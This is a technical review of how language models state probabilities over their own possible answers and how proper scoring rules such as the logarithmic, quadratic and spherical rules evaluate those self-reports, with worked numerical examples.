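# Language models' stated probabilities over their own answers: elicitation, scoring and calibration

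## What it means for a model to report probabilities over its own answers

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and every possible answer has some probability of appearing. A user can also ask the model how likely it would be to give each answer to a particular question. The reply is a forecast, which anyone with access to the model can check by asking the question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

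*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single reply, even with a percentage attached, leaves the user unaware of the other answers the model might have given, and that a model should be able to describe the whole range. Describing that range is different from stating which answer is true. The two often look alike in writing, and much confusion in the literature comes from treating them as the same.

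### From tokens to answers

The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. That gives a probability for one exact string, and exact strings are rarely what anyone cares about. On the capital of France, a model might output "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this through a collapsing function, a rule that maps every possible reply to one of a finite list of answers. The probability of an answer is then a sum over strings:

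P(answer a | question x) = Σ P(string z | x), taken over every string z that the rule maps to a.

Researchers cannot add up the probabilities of all the possible strings, so they sample replies. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question and cut each one down to a short answer. For questions outside mathematics, they also used a second language model to judge whether two short answers, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", meant the same thing. Assigning replies to answers takes some judgement. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask where a reply like "probably heads" belongs when the list of answers contains only heads and tails. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, assign every reply their parser cannot read to a separate null answer, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

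The *object question* is the question whose answer the model is asked to predict, when that question is asked by itself. The *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a given model, at given sampling settings, gives each possible answer to that question. A *self-report* is the set of probabilities the model states in words for those answers when a user asks it to predict its own answer.

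If a model gives the three possible answers to an object question, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, those numbers are its answer distribution. The model's self-report is exactly right if it states "A 50%, B 30%, C 20%". A self-report of "A 80%, B 15%, C 5%" would be wrong even if A is the correct answer to the question.

### What fixes the target

The phrase "at given sampling settings" matters, because the settings change the numbers. Temperature, written T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and at T = 0, by convention, the software always picks the most probable token. If A, B and C are single tokens and the probabilities above hold at T = 1, the same model has all of these answer distributions:

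| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |

A self-report of 50, 30 and 20 per cent is correct for only one row. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 would remove C here and leave A with 0.625 and B with 0.375. In comparisons across open-weight models, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that a higher temperature spread probability over more answers while a model reasoned. They measured this with the effective number of answers, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. It is about 2.8 in the running example and would be 3 if all three answers were equally likely.

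The wording of a prompt also affects what the probabilities should be. Wagner and Abend compare the bare fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to follow. After the bare fragment, the probability of "are" should match its frequency in ordinary text. If "are" is the most frequent continuation, it is always the right answer to the question in the second prompt, so its probability there should be close to 1. This complicates self-reports, because a prompt that asks for a self-prediction necessarily differs from the object question, yet the report has to describe the answers the model would give to the object question in its original wording.

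Reasoning before the answer changes the target in a less obvious way. When a model writes out intermediate steps, its answer distribution becomes an average over everything it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(a | x, c), where c runs over the possible reasoning texts.

Suppose that half of the model's reasoning texts lead to A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other half with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Partway through any one text, though, the model will be near one of these two distributions and far from the average. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked this by stopping a reasoning text at regular intervals and sampling 16 continuations from each point. In one example, 12 was the most common answer early on, but 18 later overtook it. A model that reports its probabilities before reasoning has to predict the average without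 going through any of the steps.

Some prompts specify these settings. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks the model in one prompt for a particular word of its own answer "at temperature 0", and in another, for ethical dilemmas, for the distribution "your future self will output after reasoning". When a prompt doesn't specify the settings, a self-report may be wrong only because it describes different ones.

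### Three probabilities for "Paris"

Kirchhof and colleagues use the question "What is the main city of France?", to which a model might answer Paris, Toulouse or Marseille. One answer can have several different probabilities, as these invented numbers show. Suppose the probability that the model's reply opens with the token "Paris" is 0.30, since replies more often open with "The" or "It". Across all wordings, 75% of its replies name Paris. When a user asks how likely it is that Paris is correct, the model states 95%.

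The 0.30 is a token probability, the 0.75 is the probability of the answer, and the 0.95 is a *correctness confidence*, a stated probability that an answer is true. They don't contradict one another because they measure different things. The token probability also changes with the preceding text. Once a reply has reached "The main city of France is", the probability that "Paris" comes next will be far higher than 0.30. Researchers can read token probabilities off the model's output if the provider exposes them, and they can measure the probability of the answer by asking the question repeatedly. To check correctness confidence, they need many questions with known answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong.

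A report's format does not determine which quantity it contains. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), the prompt asks for fewer than five candidate answers, always including "None of the above", with confidence scores that sum to one. The output has the form of a self-report, but the scores concern which candidate is correct, and the evaluation compares the prediction with a known right answer, so this is correctness confidence spread over several options. The paper by Kirchhof and colleagues now titled *SelfReflect* is harder to classify. Its model reply begins "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris", which is how people express confidence that something is true, but its metric scores the reply against 50 answers sampled from the model. With the invented numbers above, the metric would favour 75%, while the ordinary meaning of the sentence would require 95%.

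Using those words means assuming that a model's beliefs are the answers it might give, in the proportions in which it gives them. Wagner and Abend argue against that assumption.

### Why answer frequencies need not match confidence

The argument starts with a coin biased towards heads. Someone guessing unseen tosses who cares only about being right should guess heads every time. Sometimes guessing tails, to match the coin's bias, would lower their average score.

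Suppose a predictor estimates that answer A is correct with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and that these estimates are sound. If it picks its answer at random with those same probabilities, it will be right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If it always answers A, it will be right with probability 0.5. In general, a predictor that gives answer a with frequency q(a), when a is correct with probability r(a), has an expected accuracy of Σ q(a)·r(a). This is a weighted average of the r(a), so it cannot exceed the largest r(a), which is the accuracy the predictor gets by always giving the most probable answer.

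Suppose a predictor estimates that answer A has a 50% chance of being correct, B 30% and C 20%. If it aims purely at accuracy, it always answers A, so its answer distribution is (1, 0, 0) even though its confidence that A is correct is only 0.5. It should therefore report "A 100%" when asked what it will answer, and "A 50%, B 30%, C 20%" when asked what is true. Wagner and Abend note that answer frequencies would equal the probabilities of events only if the predictor's estimates were right and it sampled answers in proportion to them, which a predictor seeking accuracy has no reason to do. They conclude that many papers reporting "overconfident" models rest on a "category error", because the researchers read generation probabilities as confidence. They propose having the model state probabilities in its output, which they call second-order prediction. The accurate response is then the estimate,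 so the model no longer has a reason to give only the most likely answer. They grant that the probabilities current models state are often poorly calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations that bear on how closely real models behave like this ideal predictor. When base models (those trained only to predict text) answered without written reasoning, the frequency of their most common answer closely matched its accuracy. Where that answer made up about 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. The match often failed after further training. Among three models descended from Mistral-7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a markedly miscalibrated third, which was trained by direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to favour the responses people prefer. Models with such post-training were typically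 overconfident. This fits Wagner and Abend's account well, since pretraining rewards a model for matching a distribution, while preference training rewards it for giving the best response.

Another result fits the argument less well. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, base models' most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. A model aiming for accuracy would not spread its answers that widely. The argument describes an ideal that real models approach unevenly, and the part worth keeping is its negative conclusion that no general rule converts how often a model gives an answer into how confident anyone should be in it. A self-report doesn't need such a rule, because its target is the frequencies themselves.

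### Forecasting a repeatable event

A model's stated probabilities over its own answers can be tested on a single question. An evaluator can ask the model the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers have no influence, and the frequencies of its answers converge on the true distribution for that question. By contrast, a forecaster's 70% chance of rain tomorrow has only one outcome to compare against. If it stays dry, nobody can tell whether 70% was a bad number, and the only test is to pool many days on which the forecaster gave 70%.

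An estimate of a probability p from n independent draws has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For answer A in the running example, that is 0.125 with 16 draws, about 0.07 with 50, and 0.005 with 10,000. With 16 draws, a researcher could hardly tell whether a report of 50% or one of 60% was more accurate. Rare answers need more draws, because one with probability 0.01 will be missing from 50 draws about 60% of the time. The estimate also applies only to the version of the model sampled and may not hold after an update. Within these limits, a researcher can show that a single self-report is wrong and by how much, which is impossible for a single statement of correctness confidence strictly between 0 and 1.

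A second difference from weather forecasting is that the model also produces the outcome it forecasts, so training that changes its forecasts can also change its answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) observed this in *Strangers to Themselves* when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour.

### Where the question came from

The idea of asking a model for its whole answer distribution came up in a forum exchange in October 2024. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had fine-tuned language models to predict properties of their own behaviour, and on 18 October they posted a summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (2024). In one of their examples, the object question is which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model answers "Honduras". The self-prediction question is what the third letter of that response would be.

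A reader with the username Archimedes doubted that this tested anything introspective, since it added only one step to the original question. The worked example gave the third letter of Honduras as "o" instead of "n", and Archimedes took the error as a sign that letters make a poor test. Archimedes suggested asking the model for its three most likely choices for the next country, or for the probability of each choice, and comparing that with its answers when asked for the country alone.

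In reply, the authors cited a result they already had. They had trained a model to predict only its most probable response, yet when they sampled its predictions repeatedly, the proportions roughly matched those of its behaviour. Archimedes thought this was useful but different from the proposal. In the running example, a model that predicts "A" on half of its runs, "B" on 30% and "C" on 20% has matched its answer distribution without ever stating a probability. It may only be answering the object question and passing on the result. Archimedes compared this to a black box that returns random integers. Anyone can reproduce the distribution of their last digits by running the box repeatedly, without knowing how it works, but describing that distribution without repeated runs takes some knowledge of the box.

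James Chua, one of the paper's authors, answered that earlier work had already trained models to state a percentage for whether they would get a factual question right. That case has two outcomes, so one number is enough, but a distribution over three possible answers requires two. Chua wrote that "training models to verbalize a categorical distribution should work", though nobody in the exchange had yet run the experiment.

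## Proper scoring rules for a report over several answers

Training a model to state a distribution, as Chua suggested, requires a way to score its reports. One simple score is the probability the report gave to the answer that came up. A model that states "A 60%, B 30%, C 10%" and then answers B would score 0.3. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and warn against it despite its intuitive appeal. In the running example, where the answer distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an accurate report scores 0.38 on average and "A 100%" scores 0.5, just as the guesser in the previous section did best by always giving the most probable answer. Training on this score would therefore teach a model to exaggerate the probability of its most probable answer.

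*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the search for a better score to Brier, who in 1950 wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His solution still works for a report over any number of answers.

### What makes a rule proper

Suppose an object question has k possible answers. Write q for the answer distribution, so that q(i) is the probability of answer i, and p for the self-report. A scoring rule S(p, i) assigns a number to report p when answer i occurs. Its expected value is

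S(p, q) = Σ q(i)·S(p, i).

Higher scores are better here. Much of the literature uses penalties instead, which only reverses the signs.

A rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report has a higher expected score than the accurate one. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q. The zero-one score, which awards 1 if the report's top answer occurs and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. In the running example, an accurate report has an expected score of 0.5 and no report scores higher, but "A 40%, B 35%, C 25%" and "A 100%" also score 0.5. The zero-one score can therefore teach a model to identify its most common answer, but not to estimate how common that answer is.

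Both definitions hold q fixed while p varies. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence their own outcomes, so q can change with p. A later section applies this complication to self-reports.

A proper score stays proper when an evaluator multiplies it by a positive constant or adds an amount that depends only on which answer occurred. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) notes that such an addition does not change how much expected score any inaccurate report loses. Other adjustments can make the score improper. Meteorologists often publish skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.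 For the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible only as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### The characterisation by convex functions

Every proper rule comes from a convex function, meaning one that never rises above the straight line joining two points on its graph. McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956 and Savage another in 1971. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery proved, a rule is proper if and only if

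S(p, i) = G(p) + G′(p)·(eᵢ − p),

where G is a convex function of the report, G′(p) is its gradient at p (or a subgradient, if G has a kink there), and eᵢ is the distribution that gives answer i probability 1. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. Savage's theorem, as *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) states it, covers rules that take only finite values. Gneiting and Raftery also allow a score of minus infinity, but only when the answer that occurs had a stated probability of zero.

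*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the formula for two possible answers with a graph. The graph plots G against the probability of "yes", with a tangent drawn at the reported probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the score if the answer is yes, and its height at 0 is the score if the answer is no. For example, if G(x) = x² + (1 − x)² and the report is 0.7, the curve has height 0.58 and slope 0.8 at that point. The score is then 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.82 for "yes" and 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02 for "no". If the model actually answers yes half the time, its expected score is the tangent's height at 0.5, which is 0.42. Reporting 0.5 would have given an expected score of 0.50, the height of the curve there. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no misreport can raise the expected score.

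The same reasoning works for any number of answers. Averaging the formula over q gives S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p), and setting p = q gives S(q, q) = G(q). The expected score therefore splits in two:

S(p, q) = G(q) − d(p, q), where d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)·(q − p).

The term G(q) is the highest expected score any report can achieve, and it depends only on the answer distribution q. The *divergence* d(p, q) is the expected score lost by reporting p when the true distribution is q. It is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only when p equals q. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives the equivalent identity for penalties, in which the expected penalty is a divergence plus a generalised entropy.

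When two reports describe the same answer distribution, G(q) cancels and the difference in their expected scores is a difference in accuracy, but G(q) does not cancel between questions or between models. Under the quadratic score defined below, a model that always answers A can score 1 by reporting "A 100%". A model with the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an expected score of at most 0.38, however accurate its report is. Ranking models by average score would therefore partly rank them by how predictable their answers are. A model that can change its answers can also change G(q).

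### Four rules and what they charge for

The table gives four common rules. In it, ‖p‖ is the length of the report as a vector, √(Σ p(j)²). P(j) and Q(j) are the cumulative probabilities that p and q give to answers 1 to j, and 1{i ≤ j} is 1 if i ≤ j and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Score when answer i occurs | Best expected score G(q) | Divergence d(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln p(i) | Σ q(j) ln q(j) | Σ q(j) ln(q(j)/p(j)) |
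| Quadratic | 2p(i) − Σ p(j)² | Σ q(j)² | Σ (p(j) − q(j))² |
| Spherical | p(i)/‖p‖ | ‖q‖ | ‖q‖ − Σ p(j)q(j)/‖p‖ |
| Ranked probability | −Σ (P(j) − 1{i ≤ j})² | −Σ Q(j)(1 − Q(j)) | Σ (P(j) − Q(j))² |

All four rules are strictly proper. Suppose the distribution over answers A, B and C is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the model reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Under the quadratic rule, this report scores 0.74 when A occurs, 0.14 when B occurs and −0.26 when C occurs, for an average of 0.36. Reporting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would average 0.38. The difference of 0.02 is the sum of the squared errors on A and C.

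| Rule | Accurate report | Report of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −1.030 | −1.077 | 0.047 |
| Quadratic | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Spherical | 0.6164 | 0.6045 | 0.0119 |
| Ranked probability (order A, B, C) | −0.41 | −0.43 | 0.02 |

The rules use different scales, so the losses in the column cannot be compared across rules. The logarithmic loss is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and its corresponding divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Brier score, (1 − p(i))² plus the squares of the other stated probabilities, is a penalty equal to one minus the quadratic score, so the loss is 0.02 for both.

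The logarithmic score is *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability stated for the answer that occurred. If A occurs, the reports (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) both earn ln 0.5. The quadratic score gives them 0.625 and 0.5, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) treats the logarithmic score as the only proper local rule and recommends including it in every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts. Opponents of locality argue that a forecast that puts probability close to the outcome deserves some credit. According to *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016), the choice between locality and giving such credit "appears ultimately subjective".

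Answers can be close together or far apart only if they have an order, as when a model rates an essay from 1 to 5. For ordered answers, the ranked probability score sums a Brier penalty over every cut-off ("at most 1", "at most 2" and so on). It is the discrete form of the continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use for temperature and rainfall. If A, B and C are consecutive ratings with true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), reporting (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) moves 0.1 from B to its neighbour A and raises the expected penalty by 0.01 compared with reporting the true probabilities. Reporting (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) moves 0.1 to A from C, two steps away, and raises the expected penalty by 0.02. Under the quadratic score, the increase is 0.02 in both cases. With unordered answers such as Paris, Toulouse and Marseille, the ranked score would depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

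If the answers have probabilities q, the expected spherical score of a report p is ‖q‖ times the cosine of the angle between p and q. Multiplying every stated number by the same positive constant doesn't change that angle, so a report of "60, 30, 20", which adds up to 110, needs no correction before scoring. Under the other rules, the evaluator has to rescale it first.

### Rare answers, zeros and rounding

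The rules differ most on rare answers. Suppose the answer distribution is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and consider three inaccurate reports.

| Report | Quadratic loss | Spherical loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.76, 0.22, 0.02) | 0.0008 | 0.00038 | 0.0012 |
| (0.79, 0.20, 0.01) | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 0.0039 |
| (0.80, 0.20, 0) | 0.0008 | 0.00026 | infinite |

If the true probabilities of answers A, B and C are q = (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), the report (0.79, 0.20, 0.01) has a quarter of the excess expected loss of (0.76, 0.22, 0.02) under the quadratic score. Under the logarithmic score it has about three times as much, because it halves the probability of C. For a report p with small errors, the excess logarithmic loss is roughly ½ Σ (p(j) − q(j))²/q(j), so an error of a given size is penalised more when the answer is rarer. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (Resin, 2023)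 describes the Brier score as driven by absolute differences in probability and the logarithmic score as emphasising relative ones. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, since propriety guarantees only that an accurate report comes first.

A model that knew its answer distribution exactly and rounded to the nearest ten per cent would report (0.80, 0.20, 0). The penalty for rounding is 0.0008 under the quadratic score but infinite under the logarithmic score, because C will eventually occur and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Rounding to whole percentages makes this rarer but does not prevent it, since any answer with a probability below 0.5% still rounds to zero. A single infinite score makes the average over the test set infinite, however good the other reports were.

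Some forecasters consider this infinite penalty justified. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* cites the view that calling something extremely improbable impossible is "an unforgivable sin", along with advice to replace zeros with small probabilities that reflect the forecast's uncertainty. This argument is strong for a weather service that chose to publish a zero. But a zero in a model's self-report may only mean that the prompt asked for round numbers, in which case the penalty is a result of the requested format.

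Software that sorts free-text replies into answers makes mistakes, which cause a related problem. If a model never answers C and correctly gives C a probability of 0, one reply wrongly sorted into C gives the report a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Under the quadratic score, the same mistake changes the score for that reply by a bounded amount. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no questions, when some recorded outcomes are wrong, the true probability is no longer the best report under the logarithmic score, and clamping forecasts away from 0 and 1 improves the score.

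### What clipping does to propriety

The usual fix is to raise any stated probability below some floor to that floor before taking its logarithm, which is called clipping. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to forecast world events, acknowledges that the logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper with a floor.

Suppose the evaluator computes ln p(i) with any p(i) below 0.01 raised to 0.01, and changes nothing else. If the answer distribution is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), a model can state zero for C, still be scored as if it had stated 0.01, and divide the freed 0.02 proportionally between A and B. Being scored at 0.01 instead of 0.02 on C lowers the expected score by 0.02 × ln 2 = 0.0139 nats, but the larger probabilities on A and B raise it by 0.98 × ln(1/0.98) = 0.0198 nats, so misreporting improves the expected score. In general, a model gains by stating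 zero for any answer whose true probability is below about e (2.7) times the floor. With a floor of one in a million, the distortion is negligible unless a question has very many very rare answers.

Rescaling the clipped report so that it sums to one removes the incentive in most cases. If a report has an entry below the floor, rescaling leaves that answer with slightly less than the floor. Such a report can never match the answer distribution if every true probability is at least as large as the floor, so the accurate report is again the only one with the best expected score. Mixing every report with a small amount of the uniform distribution works less well, because the best report is then slightly more extreme than the truth, to compensate for the mixing.

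Every version of clipping leaves the size of the penalty arbitrary. After clipping and rescaling, the rounded report (0.80, 0.20, 0) loses 0.18 nats if the floor is one in a million and 0.04 if it is one in a thousand. Papers that report clipped logarithmic scores should state the floor, since the choice of floor can change which of two models scores better. It is cleaner to ask the model for enough decimal places and tell it that a zero means impossible.

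### Scoring a list of top answers plus "other"

Few questions come with a complete list of answers, so prompts often ask for probabilities for the few most likely answers and for "other". If the evaluator fixes the list in advance, "other" can count as one more answer and any proper rule applies. If the model chooses the list, this method fails because the model can raise its expected score by listing fewer answers. In the running example, an accurate report over A, B and C has an expected quadratic score of 0.38. Reporting only "A 50%, other 50%" raises it to 0.5, and "other 100%" raises it to 1, the highest score possible.

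Resin solves this by dividing the remainder equally among the unlisted answers and scoring the resulting full distribution. With three possible answers, "A 50%, other 50%" becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and scores 0.375, slightly less than the complete report. Resin proves that under this scheme an accurate longer list never has a lower expected score than an accurate shorter one. Among lists of a fixed length, the list with the highest expected score contains the most probable answers with their true probabilities.

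The proof needs one condition, that no listed answer has a smaller probability than the share given to each unlisted one. Suppose four answers have probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and a model lists the first at 50% and the last at 10%. Splitting the remaining 40% equally between the other two answers reproduces the distribution exactly, so this list would score better than one giving the two most probable answers with their correct probabilities. Resin drops the entries that break the condition and adds a small penalty.

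The quadratic (Brier) rule suits this scheme better than the logarithmic one. Resin calculated how much stopping early raises the expected penalty compared with reporting the full distribution. For five answers with probabilities (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0, 0), reporting only the top answer with its correct probability raised the Brier penalty by 0.38% and the logarithmic penalty by about 25%. For probabilities (0.5, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01), reporting the top two answers with their correct probabilities raised the Brier penalty by 0.08% and the logarithmic penalty by 0.66%.

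Dividing the remainder requires knowing how many answers are possible, and for an open question that number is unknown. Under the quadratic rule, the evaluator can let it grow without limit, so each unlisted answer's share shrinks to zero. The score is then 2p(i) − Σ p(j)² if listed answer i is correct, and −Σ p(j)² if the correct answer is unlisted, with both sums taken over the list. Each listed answer j contributes q(j)² − (p(j) − q(j))² to the expected score, so the best number to state is its true probability, q(j), and leaving it out loses q(j)². In the running example, the expected score is 0.25 for listing A alone, 0.34 for A and B, and 0.38 for all three. The logarithmic rule has no such limit, because the logarithm of a share falls without bound as the share shrinks to zero.

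### One answer, many answers or exact probabilities

The expected scores above assume that the evaluator knows q. In practice, the evaluator usually has one sampled answer or a batch of them, and sometimes has the probabilities themselves.

A score against one sampled answer is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of S(p, q). In the running example, the exaggerated report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.12 higher than the accurate report when A occurs, which is half the time, but 0.08 lower on B and 0.28 lower on C. The accurate report scores 0.02 higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.156 per draw. It therefore takes about 240 draws for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, or about 200 under the logarithmic score. One answer per question can still be used for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but it cannot show whether a low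 score comes from a poor report or from a widely spread answer distribution.

With N sampled answers, the evaluator can average the N scores, which divides the score's variance by N, or compute the divergence d(p, f) between the report p and the observed frequencies f. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, prove that divergences derived from proper scores remain proper at every sample size when computed from observed frequencies. These divergences also rank reports exactly as the average score does, because d(p, f) is G(f) minus that average and G(f) is the same for every report.

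Other measures of distance lack this guarantee. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues examined the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities. With two answers and a true probability of 0.25, a report of 0.10 had a smaller expected distance from the observed frequencies than the accurate report at sample sizes of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. The sum of absolute differences is also common. Against one sampled answer it equals 2(1 − p(i)), which is the linear score written as a penalty, so it rewards exaggeration in the same way.

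A proper divergence computed from frequencies still overstates the error, because the frequencies scatter around q. Under the quadratic rule, the average excess is (1 − Σ q(j)²)/N, or 0.62/N in the running example. With 16 draws, a perfectly accurate report appears to have a divergence of 0.039, nearly twice the true divergence of the exaggerated report. The excess is the same for every report on the question, so it does not affect their ranking.

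Repeated sampling also provides the correction. The probability that two independent answers to the same question match is exactly Σ q(j)², the unknown term in the quadratic divergence. Two draws, i and j, are therefore enough for an unbiased estimate:

Σ p(a)² − p(i) − p(j) + 1 if the two answers match (and + 0 if they don't).

For the exaggerated report, Σ p(a)² is 0.46. Two A's give 0.46 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.26, and an A and a B give 0.46 − 0.9 = −0.44. The average over all possible pairs is 0.02, the true divergence. With N draws, averaging over all pairs gives Σ (p(j) − f(j))² − (1 − Σ f(j)²)/(N − 1). Individual estimates can be negative, and replacing those with zero would reintroduce the bias.

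| Draws | Average excess without correction | Standard deviation of corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

These figures are for the exaggerated report, whose true divergence is 0.02. Fifty draws on a single question are too few to detect an error of that size. Averaging over a hundred similar questions with 50 draws each reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0026, which is small enough to detect it.

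The correction extends to models that predict one answer per run instead of stating percentages, such as those of Binder and colleagues. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased estimate of a score from samples of the forecast, using pairs of distinct samples. The evaluator can use the same method here to estimate the quadratic divergence between the distributions of predictions and answers. The estimate is the match rate between pairs of distinct predictions, plus the match rate between pairs of distinct answers, minus twice the match rate between predictions and answers.

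The logarithmic score has no exact counterpart, because no formula based on a fixed number of draws can estimate Σ q(j) ln q(j) without bias. The expected value of anything computed from N draws is a polynomial in the probabilities, and this sum is not. Computing the sum from the observed frequencies of k answers overestimates it by roughly (k − 1)/(2N) on average, which is 0.02 nats for three answers and 50 draws. Subtracting that amount removes most of the bias when every answer is fairly common, but works poorly when some answers have appeared once or not at all.

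If each answer is a single token and the provider exposes token probabilities, the evaluator can read q directly and compute the divergence without sampling error. Any measure that is zero only when p = q, such as the Hellinger distance or the sum of absolute differences, will then identify an accurate report. For longer answers, or for models that reason first, the evaluator must again sample.

### Which rule for which purpose

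Researchers have used different rules to score language models' forecasts of facts and events. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score for their main experiments. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarded a model with the logarithm of the probability that a reader of its text would give to the right answer. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) evaluates agents' estimates of their own chance of success. It reports the logarithmic score as an unbounded default, the Brier score as a bounded baseline, and a third, asymmetric rule.

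The quadratic score is the best default for measuring how well a model predicts its own answers. It stays finite when the model rounds a probability to zero, and it can be used when the list of answers is incomplete. With a correction for the limited number of samples, it also allows repeated answers to be used for an unbiased estimate of the divergence between the stated probabilities and the model's actual answer distribution. Where the answers have a natural order, the ranked probability score keeps these advantages, because it is a sum of quadratic scores and the same correction works at each cut-off. The spherical score is also bounded, but it lacks an exact correction because its best expected value involves a square root.

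The quadratic score is a poor choice when the rare answers matter most. Suppose a model reveals a password in one reply out of a thousand and reports that it never does. The quadratic loss is 0.000002, which would be lost in rounding error. The logarithmic loss, with reported probabilities floored at one in a million, is about 0.006 nats, roughly three thousand times larger. Detecting the error still takes thousands of draws or direct access to the probabilities, because a thousand replies will contain no leak about 37% of the time.

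## How models are asked, and how accurate their self-reports are

Most research on asking models for probabilities concerns correctness confidence, which is how likely an answer is to be right. The same formats can produce self-reports if the model is asked how often it would give each answer instead. A format that works well for one kind of probability may work badly for the other.

### Ways of asking

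The most direct prompt lists the possible answers and asks for a probability for each. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, tried this on text classification with 2, 6 and 60 labels. Their prompt asked for a label, then a confidence score, and finally only the probabilities of all the labels. For a sentence about feeling sad, one reply assigned 0.8 to sadness, 0 to surprise and 0.05 to each of the other four emotions. They tested the probabilities against the dataset's own labels, which served as the truth.

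Open questions have no such list, so the prompt can ask for the k likeliest answers with a probability for each. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared this format, with k = 2, to a single confidence score and to a full distribution. For open questions, the full distribution included a "None of the above" option to collect the probability of all unlisted answers. This paper, too, judged the probabilities against the correct answers. Raising k above 2 brought little improvement, which makes sense when the aim is one good number for the top answer. A self-report needs a longer list, because two answers would leave out a fifth of the model's replies in the running example.

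In a third format, the evaluator repeatedly asks for a one-word self-prediction instead of numbers, and the frequencies of the predictions form the report. Binder and colleagues used this format with the model's own answers as the target. The frequencies always sum to one, but collecting them takes about as many runs as sampling the real answers would. They also depend on how the model interprets the request. If it interprets the request as asking for its most likely answer, and that answer is "A", it should reply "A" every time, but the resulting report of (1, 0, 0) is badly wrong as a distribution. Binder and colleagues asked about a property of the answer, such as its second character, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the underlying question.

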